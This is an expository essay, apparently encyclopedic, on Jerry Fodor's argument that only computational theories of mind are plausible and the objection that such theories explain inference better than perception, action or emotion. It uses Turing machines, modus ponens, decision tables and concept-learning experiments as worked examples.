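# Fodor's argument that the computational theory of mind has no rival, and the objection that it explains only inference

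## What the computational theory of mind says and how it explains inference

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is literally a computing system and that mental processes are computations. It entered philosophy in the 1960s and was for many years the orthodox view in cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, still calls it the field's main paradigm. Its best-known defender, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that no other theory of cognition was even remotely plausible. Critics have answered that the theory accounts for inference, in which some thoughts lead to another that they support, but explains much less about perception, action and emotion.

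Defenders of the computational theory of mind hold that the mind is literally a computing system. On their view, a correct description of reasoning would describe a computation that neurons happen to carry out, but that silicon chips, or pulleys and levers, could carry out too. They need not hold that the mind is a general-purpose, programmable machine. Most of the machines in the mathematical theory of computation do one job and cannot be programmed, so the common objection that the mind is not a programmable computer does not count against the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*.

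### What the theory replaced

When the American philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the theory to philosophers in the 1960s, it had two rivals. One was behaviourism, the view that a mental state is a disposition to behave in some characteristic way. Pain, for example, would be a readiness to wince and pull back. This works badly for beliefs, because the same belief can lead to different behaviour depending on what a person wants. Suppose Mary believes that there is orange juice in the refrigerator. If she wants orange juice, she walks to the refrigerator. If she doesn't, she stays where she is, and if she wants to keep the juice from a guest, she may say there is none. Block and Fodor (1972) argue in *What Psychological States are Not* that an organism's behaviour depends in a very complicated way on its beliefs, desires, memories and what it currently senses, so nobody should expect to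 pair each mental state with a piece of behaviour.

The other rival identified each type of mental state with a type of brain state, much as physicists identify temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam, in *The nature of mental states* (first published in 1967), replied that this theory requires a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same must hold for every other mental state, so the theory would be false if hunger, for example, were one physical-chemical state in mammals and another in octopuses. Block and Fodor pointed to variation within one species, since the right hemisphere can take over language in right-handed people after an early brain injury.

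These are empirical claims that could turn out to be wrong, as Putnam more or less conceded. The octopus eye and the mammalian eye evolved separately but are nearly identical, and the physical basis of pain might conceivably have converged in the same way. Colombo reports that some critics now doubt whether the same mental state occurs in different physical materials. The objection to behaviourism looks safer. If both objections hold, psychologists need a more abstract way to describe mental states than listing behaviours or describing brain chemistry, and the mathematics of computation already provided one.

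### What Turing supplied

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, to specify exactly what a person does when calculating by rote with pencil, paper and a list of instructions. The machine has a tape as long as the job requires, divided into cells that are each blank or hold one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A table determines everything it does by specifying, for each state and symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

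If a row of strokes represents a number, a machine that adds one to it needs a table of only two lines. The machine starts in state A, with its head on the leftmost stroke.

- In state A, on a stroke: leave the stroke, move right, remain in state A.
- In state A, on a blank: write a stroke and halt.

If this machine starts with three strokes, it halts with four. The rules in its table cover only strokes and blanks, but if we read the rows of strokes as numbers, the machine correctly adds one every time. It would do the same whether it were built from brass or silicon.

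Turing argued that some machine of this kind can reproduce any procedure that a person can carry out by rote on symbols, and almost all later writers have agreed. Defenders of the theory speak of "Turing-style" computation, which replaces the machine's endless tape with a finite memory and allows for direct access to stored items, several processors working at once and an element of chance. They also have to connect this computation to sense organs and muscles, which Turing's machine lacks.

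### Putnam's machine functionalism

Putnam proposed that a creature with a mind is a probabilistic automaton. This is a Turing machine with sensory inputs and motor outputs in place of a tape, and its table gives the probability of each next state instead of fixing which state comes next. On this view, a mental state is defined by its place in the table, which specifies what causes it, what behaviour it tends to produce and which other states it leads to. Putnam suggested that to feel pain, a creature needs sensors that normally signal damage to its body, and must rank signals from those sensors very low in its preferences. An octopus and a person could both meet that description despite having quite different nervous systems.

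Philosophers call this view machine functionalism. It is a theory of mental states in general. Putnam's examples are pain, hunger, thirst, anger and aggression, and he does not treat beliefs differently from other mental states.

Block and Fodor took the theory to mean that each type of mental state corresponds to one state in the machine's table, and they raised several objections to it on that reading. Such an automaton is in only one state at a time, but a person's behavior may depend on what she is feeling and thinking at the same moment. Several automata running in parallel might solve this problem. The table also distinguishes mental states too finely. If one person's most likely response to a stubbed toe is "damn" and another's is "darn", they are in different machine states, so the theory absurdly implies that they have different types of pain.

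Thoughts pose a worse problem because a machine table is a finite list of states. A person can believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6 and so on. According to Block and Fodor, she eventually stops because her memory and lifespan are limited, not because of how she represents arithmetic. The list is therefore too short to include every thought she could in principle have. Philosophers call this open-endedness the *productivity* of thought.

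Unlike thoughts, the entries on the list are also unrelated to one another. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is called the *systematicity* of thought. If the two thoughts are just two machine states, perhaps number 318 and number 4,052, the theory doesn't explain why people who can think one can always think the other.

### Beliefs as relations to inner sentences

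Fodor kept the idea that the mind computes, but he located the structure in the symbols rather than in the machine's states. He also narrowed the subject to *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. English reports many of them with a verb and a that-clause, as in "Mary believes that there is orange juice in the refrigerator." Fodor's theory, unlike Putnam's, does not cover a throbbing pain, which we report without a that-clause. Egan (1991) also describes Fodor's proposal as a thesis about propositional attitudes. Fodor applied similar symbolic machinery to perception, but his account of what it is to be in a mental state covers only the attitudes.

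The account rests on the notion of a *mental representation*, an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. For belief it runs as follows:

> S believes that P if and only if S stands in the belief relation to a mental representation that means that P.

Here S stands for any thinker and P for any sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of Angie, who believes that David stole a candy bar. According to the schema, Angie has a representation that means that David stole a candy bar, and she stands to it in the relation characteristic of believing. If she stood to the same representation in the relation characteristic of hoping, she would hope that he stole it. If David is innocent, her belief is false because the representation is false.

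Philosophers often talk of a "belief box" and a "desire box". The boxes stand for roles that representations play, not places in the brain. A representation is in the belief box when it serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action.

The schema thus lets the relation and the representation vary independently. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980, reprinted in John Haugeland's collection *Mind Design*), Fodor argued that a serious psychology could hardly do without either kind of variation. It has to distinguish the thought that Marvin is melancholy from the thought that Sam is, and thinking that Marvin is melancholy from hoping, doubting or pretending that he is.

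An obvious difficulty for the schema is that most people believe, in some sense, that there are no elephants on Jupiter, yet very few of them had a representation of this before someone raised the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports that Fodor answered by restricting the schema to attitudes that do causal work in an actual episode of thinking. The belief about Jupiter can therefore go unrepresented until it has some effect. This restriction seems fair, but it turns the schema from an analysis of the ordinary word "believes" into a conjecture about what a science of thinking will find.

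Fodor held that these representations belong to a *language of thought*, a system of sentence-like mental representations in which thinking takes place. It is not English or Turkish, and nobody can observe it by introspection. Like those languages, it has a *syntax*, the form and arrangement of symbols as opposed to what they mean, and the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and their arrangement. For example, the inner symbols JOHN, LOVES and MARY can combine into JOHN LOVES MARY or, in another order, into MARY LOVES JOHN, which means something else.

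The computational theory explains systematicity. To think that John loves Mary, a person needs the three symbols and a way of putting them in order, which is also all she needs to think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), gives the example of a tourist in Turkey who may know how to ask for coffee with milk and sugar but be unable to say anything else, because she memorised the sentence whole. Thinkers do not seem to have such gaps, and Fodor's explanation is that they assemble their thoughts from parts.

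Productivity has the same source, as long as the rules of assembly can apply to their own results. Someone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, that woman's daughter, and so on, within the limits of memory and patience.

Productivity supports Fodor less strongly than systematicity does. Nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, and a sceptic can treat the unlimited capacity as a convenient idealisation that needs no explaining. The argument from systematicity does not require anything infinite, but its evidence is a weakness. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) observe in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that this evidence comes from the way people use sentences and from introspection, so it does not directly apply to infants or animals.

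Both arguments also share a limit that matters more for the computational theory. They support the existence of inner sentences with parts, but they don't involve computation. The case for computation rests on inference, and a philosopher could accept both arguments and still suppose that thinkers move from one inner sentence to the next by some non-computational process that nobody has yet described.

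### An inference, step by step

Take a device whose memory holds two strings of symbols:

- P
- if P then Q

The letters stand for whole sentences, P for "it is raining" and Q for "the street is wet". The device follows a single rule, called modus ponens, in four steps.

1. It searches its memory for a string that begins with the shape "if", and finds the second string.
2. It marks off whatever stands between "if" and "then". Here that is P.
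3. It looks for another string in memory that matches the marked-off part, comparing the two symbol by symbol. The first string matches.
4. It copies whatever follows "then" into an empty part of memory. The memory now also holds Q.

A Turing machine could execute every one of these steps. None of them requires knowing anything about rain or streets, or even that "if" expresses a condition. If the sentences were about whales and mammals instead, the machine would carry out the same steps. In his 1980 paper, Fodor calls such processes *symbolic*, because they operate on representations, and *formal*, because they apply to representations by virtue of (roughly) their syntax or, in his metaphor, their shapes.

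The device works according to the rule without storing the rule in its memory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related objection in his review of *The Language of Thought*. He had heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, although the program contained no such statement. Dennett concluded that people too may have beliefs that no inner sentence expresses. Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules that govern them. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces, but it need not represent a policy about queens if that policy is only a by-product of how it operates. Similarly, a person can reason by modus ponens without having a sentence in her head that states it.

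Whether the device reasons well is a question about meaning, which we can answer with a truth table. As logicians use it, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

| P | Q | if P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The device starts from P and from "if P then Q". Both are true only in the first row of the table, and in that row Q is also true. In the second row the conditional is false, and in the last two P is false. So the new string cannot be false when both starting strings are true. The table covers every combination of truth and falsehood, whatever the sentences are about, so the guarantee extends even to sentences that nobody has thought of yet.

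The guarantee holds only if the premises are true. If someone puts "it is raining" into memory on a dry day, the device will still write "the street is wet".

Matching shapes is enough to preserve truth, but only when the rule fits what the symbols mean. A device that starts from Q and "if P then Q" and writes P would be just as mechanical, but it would be unreliable, because in the third row Q and the conditional are both true and P is false. (The street may be wet because somebody washed it.) The meaning of "if … then" matters too. If that arrangement of shapes meant "P or Q", the original device would sometimes go from two truths to a falsehood, since P and "P or Q" can both be true while Q is false.

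### How a physical thing could reason

Descartes thought that reason could not come from matter and that God must have created the rational soul separately. Philosophers who don't share his theology still face the puzzle of how a physical process could also be reasoning. Physical events cause other physical events through properties such as mass, charge and shape, whereas in reasoning one thought follows another because the meaning of the premises supports the conclusion. Positing a part of the brain that reads the meanings and selects the right conclusion doesn't solve the puzzle, because that part would need a mind of its own, whose reasoning would also have to be explained.

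The computational theory of mind offers an explanation of how a purely causal process can respect meaning from beginning to end with no inner reader. Haugeland's motto for this was that if you look after the syntax, meaning the form of the symbols, "the semantics will take care of itself". An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *The Computational Theory of Mind*, breaks the explanation into two links. The first ties meaning to form. From the late nineteenth century onwards, logicians and mathematicians showed that rules which mention only the form of symbols, such as modus ponens, can keep track of relations of meaning across large parts of mathematics. The second link ties form to cause, because Turing showed that a machine can execute any procedure that consists of such rules.

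The older entry is right to call the result a compatibility proof and to add that such a proof is weak evidence that the theory is true. The device shows that a physical thing can get from premises to conclusions in this way, but not that people do. Still, Descartes could not imagine any way for a physical thing to do this, and neither of the two rival theories that Putnam argued against supplied one. Behaviourists do not posit inner premises, and identity theorists can say which brain state each thought is without explaining why one such state should lead to another that it supports.

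The mechanism also explains why anyone who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and it is dark" can infer "Ann left" from "Ann left and Bob stayed". On the classical picture, one operation detaches the first half of any string of the form "P and Q", so whoever can perform it on one of these strings can perform it on the other. This extends systematicity from what people can think to what they can infer, and here the explanation does appeal to computation.

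The computational theory requires mental processes to be formal, so Fodor thought that psychologists who accept it must study the mind without regard to whether its representations are true. His example was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that appeared to stack blocks on request, and could report where they were, make plans and discuss its actions in something like English. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had arranged the program's memory as it would have been if they did. Fodor called the program "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". All of its beliefs were false, but this made no difference to its processing, which depended only on the shape of its representations.

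Some philosophers were uneasy with this view. If I intend to walk to the grocery store, where I end up seems to depend on my intention being about the grocery store and not the post office. But if only the shapes of mental symbols have causal effects, what the intention is about seems to make no difference. Some defenders of computation have responded by dropping Fodor's restriction and allowing mental computation to be sensitive to meaning as well as form. They then have to give up his explanation of how thinking stays consistent with meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry on the language of thought, what should replace that explanation has received fairly little attention.

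Nothing in the four steps makes P a sentence about rain, either. Fodor treated the origin of meaning as a further problem, and the theory barely addresses consciousness. Even within reasoning, deduction is the easiest case for the theory. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, count induction, decision making and abduction (inference to the best explanation) among the kinds of reasoning that computation can capture, but no truth table justifies the rules in those cases.

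### The classical version and the broad version

Fodor explained inference with the *classical version* of the computational theory of mind, which holds that mental processes are rule-governed operations on structured symbols, as in a Turing machine. Many people who say that the mind computes mean something weaker. Colombo describes a cluster of positions whose holders agree that mental processes are computations of some kind but disagree about which kind. The claim they share is the *broad version*.

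Neural networks are the main reason to distinguish computation in general from computation over structured symbols. A neural network consists of simple units that pass activation to one another along connections of varying strength, and it learns by adjusting those strengths. It computes an output from an input, but it need not contain anything like the string "if P then Q", or any separate part that matches P. Fodor and Pylyshyn made much the same distinction in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they argued against networks as a theory of the mind. They wrote that both connectionist and classical theorists posit inner states that represent things, but only classical theorists are committed to representations with a syntax of parts and wholes.

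A system can be both a network and a classical computer. A digital computer is itself a network of very simple units, and some theorists expect the brain to be a network that carries out classical computation too. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, by contrast, accept a language of thought and agree that the mind computes, but they favour networks over Turing-style machines. Gilbert Harman and Wilfrid Sellars endorsed something close to a language of thought without endorsing Turing-style computation.

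The wet street example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that a network, given codes for "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", reliably produces the code for "the street is wet". Under the broad version, this is enough to count as computation. But the truth table explains the network's success only if the network responds to the form "if P then Q", whatever P and Q are. If it has instead learned many separate associations between weather and streets, its success needs another explanation, and there is no reason to expect the same success with whales and mammals. Someone who holds only the broad version may well be right that the mind computes, but cannot simply use Fodor's explanation of why its inferences tend to be good.

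## Fodor's case that no rival theory is available

A machine can get from premises to a conclusion by matching shapes, but people might reason in some other way. In the first chapter of *The Language of Thought*, Fodor gave a reason to think that they don't. He looked at the theories psychologists had of how people choose, learn and perceive, and argued that every theory worth considering treats these processes as computations. In outline, the argument is:

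1. Only computational models of cognition are even remotely plausible.
2. Computation requires a medium to compute in, which is a system of representations.
3. A remotely plausible theory is better than no theory.
4. We are therefore provisionally committed to the view that organisms have a system of representations.

Premise 1 is the *no-rival claim*. Fodor spends the chapter on this claim and premise 2 because he considers premise 3 self-evident, though that is open to question. By "provisionally" he means that the commitment lasts only as long as we credit organisms with cognitive processes and take the current theories of those processes seriously. He adds that psychologists could reasonably try to infer what the system of representations is like from the details of their theories, though he thinks only the research itself can show whether this is worth doing.

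Fodor's epigraph for the chapter in *The Language of Thought* (1975, reprinted in 2006) is a remark by US President Lyndon Johnson: "I'm the only president you've got." Fodor makes the same kind of case for computational psychology, recommending it because nobody else has a theory. A reader can accept that argument without thinking the theory especially good.

### The behaviourist rival

Fodor's main rival in mind was behaviourism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, many philosophers for much of the twentieth century thought it was the only alternative to dualism, the view that the mind is a non-physical substance. Fodor had argued in *Psychological Explanation* (1968) that this was a false choice, because inner mental states could cause behaviour and also be physical. He accused the followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who were influential at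 the time, of overlooking this possibility. Rey (2018), then a graduate student at Harvard, recalls that he was still partly influenced by Wittgenstein and W. V. Quine when he met Fodor in 1974.

This removed one motive for behaviourism without showing that behaviourism was false. In the 1975 chapter Fodor declines to argue the general question again, calling it "a dead issue". But he does explain what psychologists would lose in their accounts of choice and concept learning if they described behaviour only as responses to environmental stimuli.

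In the book's introduction, Fodor also argued against skipping psychology and explaining behaviour directly from the physics of the brain. He held, much as Putnam had in reply to the identity theory, that every mental event is a physical event, but that the events psychologists group together may have nothing in common that interests a physicist. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he concluded that psychology has its own laws, which physics will not replace.

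### Deliberate choice

In Fodor's model of choice, a person finds herself in a situation and believes that certain options are open to her. She works out what would probably happen if she took each one, and ranks those consequences by how much she wants them. Her choice depends on both the ranking and the probabilities.

Suppose Ruth has a train to catch on a rainy day and can take a bus to the station or walk. She thinks the bus may get stuck in roadworks.

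| Option | Outcome | Probability | Value to Ruth | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | dry, catches the train | 0.70 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Bus | dry, misses the train | 0.30 | −10 | −3.0 |
| Walk | wet, catches the train | 0.95 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Walk | wet, misses the train | 0.05 | −12 | −0.6 |

The total is 4.0 for the bus and 5.1 for walking, so Ruth walks. Multiplying and adding in this way is the standard rule in decision theory. Fodor's requirement is weaker, since he asks only that the choice be some function of the preferences and the probabilities. A ranking of outcomes alone would not supply the numbers in the fourth column.

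If Ruth comes to believe that the roadworks have ended and raises her estimate of the chance of catching the train by bus to 0.9, the expected value of taking the bus is 8.0, and she takes it. If she still expects roadworks but is wearing new shoes, she may value arriving wet and on time at 4 instead of 6. The expected value of walking then falls to 3.2, and she again takes the bus. In both cases the rain, the street and the bus stop are unchanged.

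A behaviourist could reply that the shoes and the source of Ruth's information about the roadworks are also part of her environment. But Ruth would go to the bus whether she read a printed notice, got a phone call from a friend or saw workmen packing up, and these stimuli have little in common except what she learns from them about the road.

Fodor's own objection concerns outcomes that never occur. Ruth walks partly because she might have missed the train by taking the bus. She didn't take the bus, so that event never happened and cannot have caused her walk. Her thought of it can be a cause, but the thought occurred in her, and behaviourists look for causes in her surroundings. They therefore have to treat her walk as a response to what was actually around her, even though she was responding to what might have happened.

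The best behaviourist reply is probably that Ruth has missed trains before after taking the bus, and that those disappointments weakened the habit. This could well be true of a commuter, but it is much less convincing for a visitor who has never seen the town. People do make sensible choices in new places. Fodor credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with the general form of this objection, that trained responses cannot account for the novelty of what people do.

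For the model to work, Ruth must represent her situation, her options, their consequences (including the ones that never come about) and her preferences among them. She must also represent her own behaviour as behaviour of a certain kind. Fodor illustrates this with the Reverend Spooner, who is supposed to have cried "Will nobody pat my hiccup?" when he wanted somebody to pick his hat up. We explain the cry by saying that he meant to utter a different sentence and slipped in producing it. The intended sentence never occurs in his behaviour, so a list of his responses would leave it out.

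Fodor admits that the model is an idealisation, since people often act without reviewing their options or considering the consequences. He needs only the claim that some agents are sometimes rational in this way. This modest claim is hard to deny, but it limits what his case can support, which includes Ruth's decision to walk but not how she keeps her balance on a wet pavement.

### Concept learning

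Experience can change what people know without teaching them anything. Fodor remarks that if a pill could give someone knowledge of Latin, she would have acquired Latin but not learned it. In what psychologists called concept learning, by contrast, the learner comes to believe something that goes beyond the examples she has met, and those examples are her evidence for it.

Psychologists studied this with sorting tasks. The experimenter shows a subject cards with red or black squares or circles, and signals after each card whether the subject has put it in the right pile. In one of Fodor's examples, red circles and black squares belong in the same pile. Suppose the subject considers three hypotheses about what belongs in that pile and sees four cards.

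| Card | Belongs in the pile? | "Red" | "Red circle" | "Red circle or black square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | yes | fits | fits | fits |
| black circle | no | fits | fits | fits |
| red square | no | fails | fits | fits |
| black square | yes | fails | fails | fits |

"Red circle or black square" fits all four cards, but so does "red circle or black square up to the hundredth card, and the other two kinds after that". Anyone can invent any number of such hypotheses. They all fit the cards seen so far, so those cards give no reason to choose among them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made the same point about scientific evidence. Fodor concluded that learners must prefer some hypotheses to others in advance, probably the simpler ones. He added that, so far as anyone could tell, how simple a hypothesis is depends on the words and syntax that express it.

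On this model the subject represents the cards, the experimenter's signals and a range of hypotheses. She computes how well the record so far confirms each hypothesis, giving simpler ones more initial weight.

Fodor supports the point about expression with a finding by Jerome Bruner and his colleagues, whose subjects learned to pick out red triangles more easily than things that are either triangles or red. This finding alone doesn't settle much, because the two rules pick out different cards. Fodor has better evidence from a case where two descriptions produce the same sorting. Accepting all and only the red triangles is the same as rejecting all and only the cards that are not triangles or not red. Subjects who reported the rule in the positive form typically learned it faster, although everyone sorted the cards the same way. If a hypothesis were just a set of cards, there would be no difference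 in speed to explain.

The result suggests that the form of a hypothesis matters to learning. It is less clear that the form belongs to an inner language, since the subjects gave their reports in ordinary words. Fodor notes that the subjects in a similar experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird were formulating their answers in English. Quick learners may also be better at putting the rule neatly.

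Behaviourists said the same experiments formed a bond between a kind of stimulus and a response. Fodor replied that the response is mostly a convenience for the experimenter. Edward Tolman had shown that a rat learning which way to turn in a maze learns something that is not specific to the movements it used to turn. Human subjects who have learned to sort red circles with black squares will usually stop if the experimenter asks them to. People also learn to tell oaks from pines without making any particular response to oaks.

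The notion of a stimulus is also a problem, because every card has endlessly many properties, including its size, its position on the table and its place in the series. A psychologist who claims reward strengthens the link between a response and the stimulus must say which of these properties counts. Fodor thought any good answer would mention the properties that the learner can represent and is trying out. He therefore held that psychologists who spoke of "habit strength" were describing the confirmation of hypotheses in other terms, and that nobody had ever proposed a different theory of concept learning.

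This makes the no-rival claim easier to defend but also weaker. If every theory on which learning depends on evidence counts as a theory of hypothesis testing, then so do the theories of behaviourists who measured habit strength. They could accept this and still ask why an increase in habit strength has to involve anything like a sentence.

### Perception

Fodor wrote that, as far as anyone knew, organisms get all their information about their surroundings through sensory mechanisms that respond to physical properties, such as the frequency and amplitude of a sound. But people rarely report what they perceive in those terms. They see that there is a robin on the lawn, or that it is time for tea. Clock hands, a digital display and a chime can all indicate that it is time for tea, though they are physically quite different.

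Perceivers must therefore get from a physical description of what reaches the senses to a description in different terms. Fodor proposed that they do this by computing a series of descriptions, drawing on what they already know. To recognise a spoken sentence, for example, a listener has to represent its acoustic properties, its speech sounds, the meaningful parts of its words and its grammatical structure. She is unaware of most of these representations. There was good evidence that an early stage represents formants, the bands of acoustic energy that help to distinguish one vowel from another, yet listeners cannot report them.

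The information that reaches the senses is always compatible with more than one state of the world, which is why there are perceptual illusions. Fodor concluded that perceivers choose the hypothesis that best explains this information. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz had proposed in the nineteenth century that perception involves unconscious inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his proposal foundational to present-day perceptual psychology.

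A description of perception in terms of stimulus and response would also run into trouble, although Fodor does not argue against behaviourists about perception. There seems to be no good way to specify the stimulus. If the response is "there's a robin", the physical stimulus varies with the light, the distance and how the bird is standing. If the stimulus is "a robin", the description assumes what needs explaining, which is how the perceiver can tell that it's a robin.

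Fodor made a similar point against the psychologist James Gibson, who was no behaviourist but was unsympathetic to computational accounts. Gibson held that perceivers detect invariants, abstract patterns that stay constant as the light or the viewpoint changes. Fodor answered that if these patterns can be as abstract as we like, we could explain how people see bottles by saying that they detect the invariant *bottle*. This objection works only if there is usually no physical pattern common to everything we perceive as a bottle. Fodor thought there usually wasn't, but offered this as his impression of the literature.

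Perception and action were thus among Fodor's evidence from the beginning. His three cases do not include deduction, the easiest process for the theory to explain. He modeled perception and considered action on reasoning. On his account, perceivers find the best explanation of what their senses register, and agents work out what would follow from each thing they might do. The cases include emotion only insofar as feelings affect a person's preferences.

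### No computation without representation

Fodor's slogan for premise 2 is "no computation without representation". To choose between two journeys, Ruth makes a calculation about both, though at most one will take place. She cannot calculate with the journeys themselves, so she needs something that stands for them. Similarly, a subject testing the hypothesis "red circle" needs something that stands for red circles in general, including those on cards she hasn't seen.

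It is less obvious that all computation requires representation in this sense. According to the encyclopedia entry *Computationalism*, a physical system computes addition if we can match its states to numbers so that the states for any two numbers cause it to enter the state for their sum. This definition leaves open whether the states stand for numbers in the way that Ruth's thoughts stand for buses. Premise 2 is safest if we restrict it to explanations like Fodor's, which mention what the agent represents. Ruth walks because she expects the bus to be late, and a psychologist who left out that expectation would no longer be explaining her choice in this way.

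A critic might accept the models as useful descriptions but deny that anything in Ruth corresponds to them. A falling stone moves according to the equations of physics without solving them, and perhaps Ruth, too, only behaves as if she had multiplied and added. Fodor concedes that his argument requires us to take the models literally, as outlines of what really goes on. He also concedes that he cannot prove that every reinterpretation of them, for example in terms of dispositions to behave, must fail. He says only that nobody has given a reason to think that one would succeed, and that success looks less likely as psychologists discover how complicated mental processes are.

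### From a medium to a language

The conclusion of the numbered argument mentions a system of representations but not a language. In a footnote, Fodor leaves open at this stage whether the representations are images, semaphore signals or sentences of Japanese. Fodor's later account of belief combines two claims that Egan (1991) separates in *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought*. The first is that propositional attitudes are relations to inner items that carry meaning, and the second is that these items have parts arranged like those of a sentence. A person could accept the first and still deny the second.

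Fodor thought that a little reflection on choice would get us to a language. He gives three reasons:

- There is no limit to how complicated a situation or an option can be, so the system must be able to produce indefinitely many representations.
- The representations must refer to things and be true or false of them.
- They must be able to describe states of affairs that are possible but not actual.

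Ruth's case shows why Fodor needs the first reason. Imagine a device with eight dials, one for each probability and each value in her table, wired to multiply each pair and add the results for each option. It would choose to walk, though it contains nothing like a sentence. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke made an objection of this kind. He argued that the states that carry out cognitive processes need not have any syntactic structure, according to *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* (1985), a University of Washington dissertation that has the same title as Egan's paper and defends Fodor against him. Fodor would answer that the device can handle only this one decision. If a friend offers Ruth a lift, she can simply consider the offer, but somebody has to add more dials to the device.

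This is a good answer to the dials, but it doesn't rule out maps. A mapmaker can combine a small stock of symbols to show indefinitely many places, the map can be accurate or inaccurate, and a planner's map can show a road that nobody will ever build. Maps therefore seem to meet all three of Fodor's conditions.

Maps seem to lack logical structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps. This helps Fodor, because two of his cases involve logical structure. Ruth's predictions take the form "if I take the bus, I will probably catch the train", and the subject in the sorting task has to arrive at "red circle or black square". A purely map-like mind would struggle with both. Perception, his third case, helps him less, since the Stanford Encyclopedia reports doubts about whether perceptual representations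 have any logical structure. Fodor suggested later in the book that images exist alongside inner sentences and interact with them. So his three cases may all require representations, but they do not show that all three use the same kind.

There is also a gap between representations in the nervous system and a person's beliefs and desires. *Computationalism* illustrates it with the sentence "the dog bit the boy". Suppose, as psycholinguists say, that a listener understands this sentence by constructing a parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. The tree represents noun phrases and determiners. The listener may believe that a certain dog bit a certain boy, but the tree doesn't represent that, and most listeners have no beliefs about determiners. So even if the theory is correct and the brain is full of computations over structured representations, it doesn't follow that believing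 something is a relation to an inner sentence.

Fodor saw part of this difficulty. Near the end of the chapter he writes that he has at best shown that there is "a language of computation", because thinking is something organisms do, while many of the processes he has described may go on only in their nervous systems. He didn't think this mattered for psychology, because psychologists want to know what causes behaviour, and the causes may include both things a person does and things that merely happen in her. This is a reasonable defence of psychology, but if the argument is meant to show what beliefs are, the parse tree is still the wrong kind of evidence.

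The case of choice avoids the problem, because its representations have the right contents. Ruth does believe that the bus may be late, and we would have said so before hearing of any computational theory. The difficulty here is that so much of the model is common sense. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that everyday explanations by belief and desire leave entirely open how those states are realised. Children can give such explanations by the age of six or so, and there is no evidence that they have any view about what beliefs are made of. Egan allows that beliefs and desires are inner causes of behaviour, but denies that each must correspond to a separate structure in a theory of how the mind works. She compares them to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though the complicated chemical structure that realises it probably has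 no special importance in biochemistry.

Fodor could reply that his model goes beyond common sense, since it has Ruth calculating, and a calculation needs something to work on. But Fodor adds the calculation himself, and the everyday facts about Ruth do not require it to use sentences. He has better evidence for computation over structured representations in the study of speech, but the contents there are mostly not things that people believe. The argument would be considerably stronger if a single case supplied both good evidence for such computation and contents that people believe. Concept learning comes closest, because "red circle or black square" is something the subject believes and its form seems to affect how easily she learns it.

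### A conclusion that depends on the date

Fodor assumes that the mind computes and does not try to prove it. He calls it an empirical question whether psychological processes are computational, and says in a footnote that he aims to work out what follows if they are. In another footnote he admits that if nobody could give a formal account of how people come to hold their beliefs, we could not regard learning as computation. His working assumption in the book is that such an account is possible.

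The evidence for premise 1 is therefore a survey of the field, and it was a fair one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in the 1960s and 1970s cognitive scientists almost universally modelled mental activity as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. It presents Fodor as arguing from scientific practice that we have good reason to believe in a language of thought because the best theories posit one. Fodor himself claims less for the theories, which need only be remotely plausible, but he goes further in holding that they have no rivals.

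Fodor sometimes claims more than a survey of existing theories can support. On concept learning, he writes that only one kind of theory has ever been proposed, and then that only one kind seems conceivable. The journals of 1975 could support the first claim but not the second, because psychologists might not yet have thought of an alternative. In the 1980s many psychologists took up neural networks, which compute without any obvious inner sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the language of thought describes these networks as a serious challenge to the 1975 argument, and by 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing from productivity and systematicity instead.

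## Whether a weak theory is better than none

Fodor did not argue for his third premise, that a remotely plausible theory is better than no theory. It sounds like common sense, but it leaves open what the theory is better for. Someone who prefers a weak theory to none may believe it, accept it for the time being, or only think it worth working on. She can have good reason for one of these without having good reason for the others.

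To believe a theory is at least to think it more likely true than false. A theory with a one in ten chance of being true is remotely plausible, but nobody should believe it just because no one can name another, since the true theory may be one that nobody has described yet.

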